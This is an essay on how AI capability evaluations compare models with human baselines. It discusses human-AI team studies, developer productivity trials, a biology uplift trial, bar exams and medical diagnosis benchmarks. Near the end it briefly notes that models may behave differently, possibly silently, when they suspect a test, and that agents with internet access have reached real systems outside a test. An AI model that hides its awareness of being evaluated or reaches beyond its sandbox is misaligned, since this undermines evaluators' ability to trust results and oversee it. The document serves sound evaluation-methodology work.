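*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest collection of such comparisons. It is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies statistically, and it covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, giving 370 comparisons in all.

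On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

This average combines two very different results. When people were better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, where the AI was equally accurate on both.

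| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI's score is the same in both rows, but the pair's score differs by 21 points, so the score of an AI system alone can't predict how well people will do with it.

A simple model shows what else matters. Suppose the pair is always right when both partners would be right alone, and always wrong when both would be wrong. Then

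pair's accuracy = B + qD,

where B is the share of cases in which both would be right, D is the share in which exactly one would be right, and q is how often the pair settles on the right answer in those cases. If the mistakes of people and AI are unrelated, B is about 0.40 for the reviews (0.73 × 0.55) and D is about 0.48. A score of 69% then means that q was about 60%. If people had simply followed the AI every time, q would have been 69%.

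For the birds, the same calculation gives a q of about 86%, compared with 61% if people had always kept their own answer. So people who were good at the task also seem to have been good at judging when to trust the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that this explains the overall pattern. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision.

The kind of task mattered too. On average, human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone when they had to choose from fixed options (g = −0.27). They did better on average when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but this result came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference.

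Most of these experiments predate current chatbots. The meta-analysis also covers only studies in which the person and the AI could each attempt the task alone. It therefore leaves out tasks that neither could do without the other, which would be the best case for working together.

### Experienced developers, slower and then perhaps faster

Scores don't show how long people take. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this with programmers working on their own projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on the software they were working on. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. They then estimated

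change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Both the forecasts and the developers' own impressions were therefore poor substitutes for measurement here.

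METR started a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new developers (from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase).

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

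A study can miss a benefit of AI if participants hold back the tasks that AI speeds up. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. If AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't change the rest, it would save her 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. But if she keeps those four tasks out of the study because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the researchers will measure no saving.

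Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to report how long a task took. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much faster.

### Novices in a laboratory

The gap between a model's knowledge and the results people get with its help may be wider when the work is physical. Models do better than experts on some written tests of laboratory biology, which has led to concern that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

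The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using AI. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

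Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI gave some help. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so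 it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The trial is therefore consistent with either no benefit or a substantial one. It also provides little evidence about what people could do with newer models or with software built for laboratory work. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

### Where the help gets lost

For a model's advice to help, the person has to give it the relevant facts, the model has to answer correctly, and the person has to act on the answer. Suppose someone supplies all the necessary facts 80% of the time, the model is then right 90% of the time, and she follows correct advice 80% of the time. If she can't succeed in any other way, her chance of success is

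0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 58%.

A better model that is right 99% of the time would raise this only to 63%. A benchmark that supplies all the facts and marks the model's answer directly would show a gain of 9 points, while the person using the model would gain less than 6.

In Bean and colleagues' trial, people often left out facts that the chatbot needed. For example, a patient may not mention the timing of a headache because she doesn't know it matters. Benchmarks avoid this problem because an expert has already written the question and included the necessary facts. A model that asks good questions could recover some of the missing facts, so tests with incomplete instructions are useful.

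People also reject good advice. In the same trial, the chatbots often mentioned a relevant condition that people then left out of their answers. In the hotel review task, people would have been more accurate if they had never overruled the AI.

Novices are more likely to accept bad advice. The models in the laboratory trial often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. An expert might have noticed these mistakes. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to request the right ones. Using the models more didn't predict success at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a hand movement by watching it.

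Even people who catch the AI's mistakes lose time doing so. The developers in METR's first trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. In the screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and correcting its output and 4% waiting for it. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes of reviewing and correcting and 5 of waiting. Writing prompts took additional time, so the AI would have had to save more than 15 minutes elsewhere for the developers to finish as quickly as they would have without it.

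How people divide the work with a model can matter as much as how well they judge its answers. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Chen and Chan (2024) in which people had a model either write a text for them or comment on their own draft. Comments helped non-experts produce work closer to that of experts. Having the model write the text made experts' work worse, apparently because they stayed too close to its draft.

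### Should evaluations include people?

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that researchers should test people and AI together much more often. Part of their argument is about validity. If people will use a system, their judgement and mistakes will determine much of the result, and a test without people leaves these out. They point out that tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon already test a person and a model together.

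Developers try to do well on the benchmarks that others use to judge them, and most benchmarks test whether a model can do a task in place of a person. Kulveit and colleagues think this steers the industry towards replacing workers and away from skills such as asking questions, expressing uncertainty and helping people learn. They cite Bansal and colleagues (2021), who showed that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, because people may find its errors harder to predict.

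I find the argument about validity stronger. Team benchmarks would plausibly produce better assistants, but it is less clear that they would protect jobs. An employer whose staff become twice as productive with an assistant might take on more work or keep only half the staff.

They propose keeping tests of models alone, which are quick and cheap, to screen for basic abilities. They would then test with simulated users while a system is being designed, and save real participants for systems close to release. As a first experiment, they suggest giving real programming problems to people alone, AI alone, people working with AI at the same time, and people and AI working in turns. Participants would also solve other problems without help before and after. The experiment would measure both what people can do with AI and what they retain afterwards, which none of the trials above did.

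#### Cost and noise

Tests with people are slow and expensive. Researchers can run a benchmark on a new model in an afternoon, while the laboratory trial took eight weeks, 153 volunteers and a fully equipped laboratory. Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing platforms and recruiting participants online, and give the example of LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots' answers. LMArena shows that many people will take part in a task that takes a minute, but choosing the better of two answers measures what people like rather than what they can do with a chatbot's help.

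People also vary much more than repeated runs of a model, so researchers need many participants to detect a modest effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims instead of the usual 0.05. That would reduce false positives, but a typical trial would need about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

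Another problem is that people in the control group may use AI even though they agreed not to. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI to help them study. Excluding them didn't change the conclusions, but keeping AI out of a trial run in people's homes or offices would be much harder.

One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a paper on the obstacles to this kind of research, described existing trials of people using AI as "really methodologically poorly designed and not controlled". This criticism seems too harsh for the trials by Goh, Becker, Hong and their colleagues, which all assigned the help at random. It applies better to studies that compare people who chose to use AI with people who didn't.

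#### Results about old models

A trial can also be out of date by the time it is published. The physicians used GPT-4 in late 2023, and the results appeared in a journal in October 2024. The laboratory trial finished in August 2025 and came out in February 2026. Another expert in *Studying People to Study AI* said developers update models too often for every version to be tested with people.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to keep the same version of a model throughout a trial, so that everyone gets the same help. The laboratory trial instead added new models, including GPT-5, as companies released them. This kept the help closer to what people could get outside the trial, but made the result harder to attribute to any one model.

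Testing with simulated users would be much faster. A second model can play a patient who answers only the questions asked, and researchers can repeat the test with every new release. Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated users probably understate people's biases, tiredness and variety, and would use them only for early screening. Researchers still have to compare simulated users with real ones, and that comparison will also become outdated as people get used to working with AI.

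Old trials are still useful for what they show about people, who change more slowly than models. A patient who doesn't know which symptoms matter will leave some out whichever chatbot she uses. But researchers have to measure the assistance gain again for each new generation of tools, and METR's second study suggests this will get harder as fewer people agree to work without AI.

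## Comparing models with people who have more or less help

A lawyer and a language model can both score 80% on a law exam with different abilities. Suppose half the marks are for knowing legal rules and half are for applying them to a client's facts. The lawyer might get 70% on the first half and 90% on the second, while the model gets 98% and 62%. A firm whose clients bring unusual problems would learn little from the equal totals.

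The imbalance in this example is realistic. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) rated test questions on 18 demands, such as knowledge and reasoning, and estimated what share of the world's population could meet each level of each demand. Current models ranked higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other abilities. The estimates are rough because the researchers used a language model to extrapolate from the people who had taken the tests to everyone else.

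Evaluators usually compare a model with a human baseline, the scores of people on the same tasks. Those people may have had more or less help than the model, which makes the comparison harder.

### GPT-4 and the bar examination

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, the predecessor of the NextGen exam, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400.

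Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of the top-10% figure. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles (the percentage of test-takers who scored lower). The closest match was an unofficial conversion from the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois, which put a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez therefore compared the same GPT-4 score with the scores of other groups.

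| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez gives both figures for the last group, 48th in the summary and 45th in the table of results. The estimates for first-time candidates assume that scores follow a bell curve. To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, we have to remove everyone below the pass mark:

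percentile among those who passed = (F(s) − F(c)) / (1 − F(c)),

where F(s) is the share of all first-time candidates who scored below GPT-4 and F(c) is the share who failed. If 27% failed, for example, the 62nd percentile becomes (0.62 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about the 48th. The model did equally well in every row of the table, and only the people changed.

Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays had been marked. He also found that GPT-4 did better on the multiple-choice questions when the prompt included a few worked examples, which human candidates don't get during the exam.

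Another objection, made by Martínez, is that people take the exam closed-book, while GPT-4 could effectively take it "open-book" because it had learned from so much legal text. The comparison is only partly right, since a model can recall a rule incorrectly and has no page to check. But it still has an advantage that the examiners deliberately deny to people.

Even a correct percentile wouldn't show that GPT-4 could work as a lawyer. A bar exam supports conclusions about human candidates partly because they share abilities it doesn't test, such as calming an anxious client, noticing that he is leaving something out, and remembering the following week what he said. *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) lists strategic judgement, client interaction and ethical decisions as parts of legal practice that standardised exams mostly miss.

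Suppose 95 of every 100 people who pass a licensing exam can take clear instructions from a client. The licensing board can then rely on a pass without testing this skill. Among models that pass, the figure might be 95 or 5, and we can't learn which from the exam. In Kane's terms, the extrapolation from the test to the job depends on facts about people that may not hold for models. Models may still have the abilities the exam doesn't test, but someone has to test for them separately.

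Martínez also questions how well the exam measures human lawyers. It covers general principles instead of the law of any particular state, and lawyers don't usually answer multiple-choice questions in their work.

### Where models stand on professional examinations now

Models now get nearly all of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions right. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a legal AI model of the same name, compares the model with others on these questions and on the Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark. The table shows results for six of the large models.

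| Model | Bar exam, multiple choice | Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 76.1% |
| Thomson-1.0-Large | 90.8% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.3% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.8% | 70.6% |

Gemini came first on the bar questions and last of these six on the agent tasks. The rank correlation between the columns is about zero, but it would be 0.7 without Gemini, so the table is weak evidence about models in general. Gemini may have worked badly with the agent benchmark's harness. Still, an employer who chose a model by its bar score would have picked the worst of the six for the agent tasks. Thomson's developer ran this comparison and had an interest in the results.

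Results on written examinations are more mixed. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) reports a mock version of part of the Thai bar exam, taken by 42 law students and eight models. Examiners wrote three new essay questions, so no model could have seen them, and marked the answers without knowing that any came from models. The models averaged 13.1 out of 30, below the usual pass mark of 15 but within the range of the students' scores. The eight ranged from large commercial models to open ones, so their average doesn't represent the best models available.

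The marking was uncertain. When an answer reached the right conclusion but left out the decisive section of the law, two examiners gave it 6 to 8 marks out of 10 and the third gave it 1 or 2. A difference that large on one question could decide whether a candidate passed.

*TW-LegalBench* (2026) found that five models met the threshold for Taiwan's bar exam but none passed its exam for judges and prosecutors. Other language models marked those answers. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on all four Indian law exams with objective questions. But on three written papers, all five graders gave the human candidate a total 9 to 50 marks higher than Gemini's.

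Models did better on finance exams. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 980 questions from mock Chartered Financial Analyst exams, and most passed all three levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92.0% on the written answers at the highest level.

### Microsoft's test of diagnosis

In 2025, Microsoft compared an AI system with practising physicians on a task much closer to work than a multiple-choice exam. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an exercise that a person or a model could do step by step:

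1. The test-taker reads two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils.
2. She can ask about the patient's history or examination, or order specific tests. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only what she asks for.
3. If she orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, so that a missing result doesn't hint that she is on the wrong track.
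4. She commits to one diagnosis. Another model marks it, and the researchers add up the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

Twenty-one physicians from the United States and Britain took part, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, had one language model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs. One kept a list of likely diagnoses, another looked for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and a third objected to expensive tests.

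| Test-taker | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost setting | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The models did all 304 cases and the physicians did only the 56 newest, but this doesn't explain the gap, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. The panel doesn't explain much of the gap either, since o3 was already right 78.6% of the time without it. With o3, the panel mainly reduced the cost.

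The physicians worked with much less help than usual. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the published cases are online and a search could have turned up the answer. The researchers also wanted to measure what the physicians could do themselves. But they acknowledge that physicians in practice can search, read textbooks, consult colleagues and use AI, and that generalists would refer some of these patients to specialists.

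Nobody measured how much ordinary references would have helped. UpToDate probably had little effect on pass rates in the ABIM trial, but those physicians were answering questions for a certificate they had already earned. A generalist facing a rare case might gain much more from a reference. The physicians in the study also had a reason to hurry, because the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as they could. Although there was no time limit, they spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case.

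The study is evidence that, on hard cases in a text interface, the system diagnosed far more accurately than generalists working alone from memory. It doesn't show how the system compares with the care a patient would get. Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital team.

To test the claim about practice, researchers would need cases that aren't online yet. They could give all the physicians their normal references, colleagues and specialists, and give a random half the AI system as well. A third condition would test the system alone, as Goh and colleagues did with GPT-4. The cases should include common illnesses and people with nothing seriously wrong. Every patient in Microsoft's set had a condition to diagnose, so the study couldn't measure how often the system would alarm a healthy person.

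### Baselines with the web, with time and with AI

Other researchers have given the people in their baselines more help, for different reasons.

Rein and colleagues (2023) designed GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so that people couldn't answer the questions just by looking them up. They gave the questions to skilled people with training in other fields, who could use the web and spent more than half an hour on a typical question. These non-experts got 34% right, compared with 65% for experts in the right field and 25% for guessing. The web was little help to people who didn't know enough to choose a search term or recognise a relevant page.

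This baseline shows that the answers are hard to look up. It isn't a standard for human performance, although people sometimes use it as one. The most popular part of the benchmark, GPQA Diamond, contains only questions that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong, so the non-experts' score on it is low by design. Romero and colleagues put experts at about 70% on this part and leading models at 85% to 88%.

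Kwa and colleagues at METR (2025) timed skilled professionals on software and research tasks, then used those times to estimate the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take a professional two hours, its "time horizon" is two hours. The professionals could look things up online but weren't supposed to use AI.

That rule affects the unit of measurement. Suppose a task takes a professional eight hours without AI and four hours with it. A model that completes half of such tasks has an eight-hour horizon under METR's method, but the same model would have a four-hour horizon if the professionals had used AI.

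Familiarity with the work also affects how long people take, and it can save more time than many tools. On a small set of METR's own software tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software. In May 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

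*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared people using AI with AI working alone. In each of its seven tasks, the test-taker builds an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks suppliers' invoices against contracts. A language model plays the client and gives its requirements only when asked. Two people tried each task using Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, with a flexible limit of four hours. Opus 4.8 worked alone in a different harness. The table gives scores out of 100.

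| Agent to build | Two people with AI | Opus 4.8 alone, average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice checking | 99, 99 | 72 |
| Records of customer calls | 45, 74 | 64 |
| Compliance review | 43, 66 | 35 |
| Slides | 43, 64 | 70 |
| Airline customer service | 56, 68 | 61 |
| Questions about customer data | 51, 70 | 65 |
| Bank customer service | 9, 21 | 9 |

Averaged over the seven tasks, people using the model scored 58 and the model alone scored 54. The four-point difference is a rough estimate of what a person adds to the model. The gap between people and AI in Microsoft's study measures something different, because there the people and the AI worked separately.

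People seem to have added most by asking questions. They got 83% of the requirements out of the simulated client, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8. The estimate is very uncertain because there were only two people per task, they used a different harness from the model, and the model's average includes only builds that succeeded. Running Opus 4.8 alone in Claude Code, with the same time limit, would give a cleaner comparison.

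### Time, text, money and attempts

More time can raise a score, just as a better tool can, because it gives the test-taker more chances to notice a mistake, try another method or check the answer. People and models use extra time differently, so which of them scores higher can depend on how much time they get.

The best-known example is RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024. Wijk and colleagues gave seven AI research tasks, such as making a program run faster, to 61 human experts and to agents built on the leading models of the time. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the agents. With 32 hours in total, split over several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high.

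The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, so they made quick progress, but they gained less from extra hours. In an invented example, an agent has 30 points after one hour and then gains 2 an hour, while a person spends the first hour reading and then gains 10 an hour. The agent leads 32 to 10 after two hours, but by eight hours the person is ahead 70 to 44. Their scores are equal after 4 hours and 45 minutes, so an evaluator could make either one come out ahead by choosing the time limit.

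Anthropic's hiring test still showed the same pattern in January 2026, when Claude matched the best applicant within two hours but the best human solution with unlimited time was better. AppSci-Bench is newer, but it gave people only one time limit, so it can't show whether their small lead would grow or disappear with more time.

A model and a person given equal hours don't have equal budgets in other respects. In Microsoft's study, running the model cost about 15 cents a case, while a physician spent nearly 12 minutes. If both had the same money for each case, the system could have worked through it many times. But Microsoft did track spending on medical tests, and the low-cost setting of MAI-DxO beat the physicians by 60 points while spending about a fifth less on tests, so more testing can't explain its advantage.

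The amount of text a model generates matters too. Srivastava and colleagues tested the newer Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and in their own harness, scoring it by the worst of three builds on each test case. When they told it to write its own tests and keep improving its agent, it scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in their harness. But Claude Code didn't apply their harness's limits, and the model generated about twice as much text in Claude Code. Without the instruction to keep improving, it generated about the same amount in both, and scored 51.7% in Claude Code and 55.7% in their harness. The difference in text doesn't fully explain the change in scores, because results varied a lot between builds and the model never reached the text limit in their harness.

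Scoring a test-taker on the best of several attempts, as pass@4 does, is more generous than scoring on the worst. If a test-taker succeeds 60% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will succeed 94% of the time, but all three will succeed only 22% of the time.

A model with three attempts can therefore look much better or much worse than a person with one, even if they are equally likely to succeed each time. AppSci-Bench has a milder version of this problem. Srivastava and colleagues report that the model trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks, and their table shows that it did so on six of the seven. This compares the better of two human attempts with the model's average over three. Compared with the average of the two people, the model was behind on four tasks and ahead on three.

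### Three kinds of equality

To compare people and models fairly, evaluators can try to give them the same tools, equally useful tools, or the conditions in which each normally works. Here are invented scores for a lawyer and a model on one set of legal problems.

| Rule | Lawyer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Same tools: neither has any reference material | 70 | 80 |
| Equally useful tools: the lawyer gets a law library, since the model has learned from one | 85 | 80 |
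| Normal working conditions: the lawyer has a library, colleagues and an AI assistant, and the model has web search | 92 | 90 |

Giving both sides the same tools is the easiest rule to state and check. Microsoft largely followed it, since the physicians and the models read the same summary and questioned the same Gatekeeper. But the same tool can help two test-takers by very different amounts. A calculator helps a person with long multiplication and may do nothing for a model that already gets the answer right. A ban can be just as uneven. Without the web, a physician loses most of her written sources, while a model keeps whatever it learned from them in training. In ARC-AGI-3, the human testers had to remember what had happened in a game, while the model had a written record.

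Making the tools equally useful sounds fairer, but it is hard to say what that means. It can't mean that both sides gain the same number of points. If the lawyer and the model each gain G, then

(lawyer's score + G) − (model's score + G) = lawyer's score − model's score,

so the comparison with help would always give the same difference as the one without it. A better definition is that the help should remove the same obstacle for both. The law library does this if the obstacle is remembering rules. Someone still has to decide which obstacles count, and how good a library matches what a model has learned. Two careful evaluators could disagree about both.

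An employer learns most about her actual choice when people are tested under their normal working conditions. But if the lawyer normally works with an AI assistant, her score of 92 no longer measures what people can do without AI. The assistant may even use the model she is being compared with. Normal conditions also change as tools improve, so a baseline from people using Opus 4.8 will soon be out of date.

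These aims conflict in Microsoft's study. Letting physicians search the web would have made their conditions closer to normal, but they could have found the published answers. Allowing them only a fixed medical reference would have made up for some of the model's training, but the two sides would no longer have had the same tools. Unpublished cases would prevent leaked answers, but the researchers would still have to choose between the other aims.

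Readers can only judge which kind of equality a comparison achieved if the researchers report what resources each side had, and researchers often report too little about the people. A 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues found widespread problems, which Romero and colleagues summarise as samples that were small or chosen for convenience, people and models answering different sets of questions, and results without any measure of uncertainty. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of benchmark papers, counted 146 that compared models with people and 305 that didn't. Under at least one reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), developers should now describe the resources that people in a baseline could use.

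## Choosing and reporting the conditions of a test

Evaluators have to decide what counts as help before they choose what help to allow. Researchers disagree, for example, about whether a notebook that the harness keeps for a model is an outside aid or part of the system being tested.

### The model or the whole system

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing abilities one at a time. The researchers define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking, which they divide into ten abilities worth 10% each. By their marking, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it.

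In one memory test, the model reads a phone number and has to repeat it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The tester must turn off web search and other external tools, and start a new session before asking for the number. In the original session, the number might still be in the context window, so the model could copy it without having stored anything.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about what they call "capability contortions", in which developers use a model's strengths to make up for its weaknesses. With a long context window, a model can reread a whole software project before each task and seem to remember it. This takes a lot of computing, and it stops working when a task builds on weeks of earlier work. Web search can also hide a model's inability to recall facts reliably from its training, or its lack of lasting memory of its own work with a user.

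This argument is most convincing when the test is short and the job is long. Suppose a law firm spends an afternoon testing an assistant on a case whose documents all fit in the context window. The assistant answers every question correctly, but the firm can't tell whether it remembers earlier work or rereads everything each time. Three months later, the file is ten times as large and the assistant has lost track of what the client agreed to in the first week.

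One could argue that a workaround is good enough if it works for the whole job. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside and the parts may be hard to separate. A score for the model alone also doesn't show how the product will perform with its tools. They add that the human brain has specialised parts too, so AI systems aren't unusual in being made of modules.

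Their practical point is strong for products that search or summarise without telling the user. But evaluators don't always need to take a system apart. If a product has a setting for web search, they can turn it off and see what changes, even if the rest of the product is secret.

Burnell and colleagues accept that their approach has drawbacks. The intelligence they attribute to a model would depend on its harness, which they compare to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Search would also spoil a test of memory for historical events, because the score would measure how well the system searches. They would decide such cases test by test and at least give people in the human baseline the same tools. That makes the comparison fairer, but a memory test in which both people and models can search still measures how well they search.

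The two groups' views are closer than they first seem. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might itself be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it works. So they object only to additions that substitute for an ability and do just part of its job. Both groups also recommend scoring each ability separately, because an overall score can hide a serious gap. A system could reach 90% on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use without being able to store any new memories.

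I think most of the remaining disagreement is about which conclusion the score has to support. A firm that buys an assistant can count the assistant's notebook as memory, provided the notebook will be available every day and won't fill up. A researcher who claims that the model itself has learned something has to test the model without the notebook.

### Matching the conditions to the purpose

Official guidance also starts from the purpose of the test. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests, announcing them in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Nine countries and the European Union built on that draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators.

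The guide names three aims for a test's procedure: results should be comparable across models, conditions should resemble real use as far as is practical, and the cost should stay under control. These aims often conflict. For example, giving every model the same plain prompt makes comparison simple, but few customers may use the models that way.

Similarly, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network notes. Internal validity means that the score has the cause the evaluators think it has, so a high score from a leaked answer key would fail. External validity means that the result holds outside the test, and reproducibility means that someone else can repeat it.

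The table gives my suggestions for five common purposes.

| Purpose | Help to allow | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing one ability | Nothing that could do the tested work | The score with and without each kind of help |
| Comparing models | The same for every model, or the best set-up for each | The score under a labelled set of conditions, with its cost |
| Predicting performance in use | What users will have | The average, and how often and how badly it fails |
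| Finding out whether a model is dangerous | What a capable attacker could assemble | The average and the highest score |
| Deciding whether a person is competent | What everyone in the job can rely on, plus a part without it | Two scores, each with its own pass mark |

#### Diagnosis

Suppose a hospital's AI assistant keeps getting doses wrong for patients with failing kidneys. Its developers can look for the cause by adding one kind of help at a time. They might first put the correct entry from the drug reference into the question. If the mistakes stop, the assistant was probably failing to find or recall the entry. If the mistakes continue, the developers can add a calculator. If the assistant still gets doses wrong with both, it may be misreading the patient's record or choosing the wrong formula.

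The format of a question can also cause mistakes, so Burnell and colleagues advise testing each ability with several kinds of task, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

#### Comparison

The International Network separates how evaluators mark answers from how they obtain them. The marking should always be the same for every model, but whether the prompts and settings should be too depends on the question the test is meant to answer. A prompt that suits one model may work badly on another, and a low score would then be weak evidence of what the second model can do. ARC Prize deals with this by publishing two labelled scores, one with a common harness and one with the developer's own features.

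If evaluators adapt the set-up to each model, they should spend similar effort on each. Otherwise the ranking partly shows which model they worked on longest. They should also record which company ran the model, because companies can offer the same open model with different context windows, or in a compressed form that performs worse.

#### Performance in use

A hospital that wants to know how an assistant will perform on its wards should test it there, or somewhere very similar, with the same harness, drug database and safeguards, and with ordinary staff writing the prompts. Burnell and colleagues call this kind of test essential before a system goes into use, and don't think tests of separate abilities can replace it. They also point out that speed matters. An assistant that fixes a fault in one minute is usually worth more than one that takes six hours, even if both get full marks.

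Realistic conditions also matter because models sometimes behave differently when something in the task suggests that it is a test. According to the International Network, evaluators should report when a model mentions that it might be in a test, but a model may notice without saying so.

If users will have web search, the test should include it, with some protection against search-time contamination. The International Network advises turning off internet access for tests that don't need it. Agents with live internet access have also reached real systems outside the test, which is another reason to restrict that access.

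#### A person's competence

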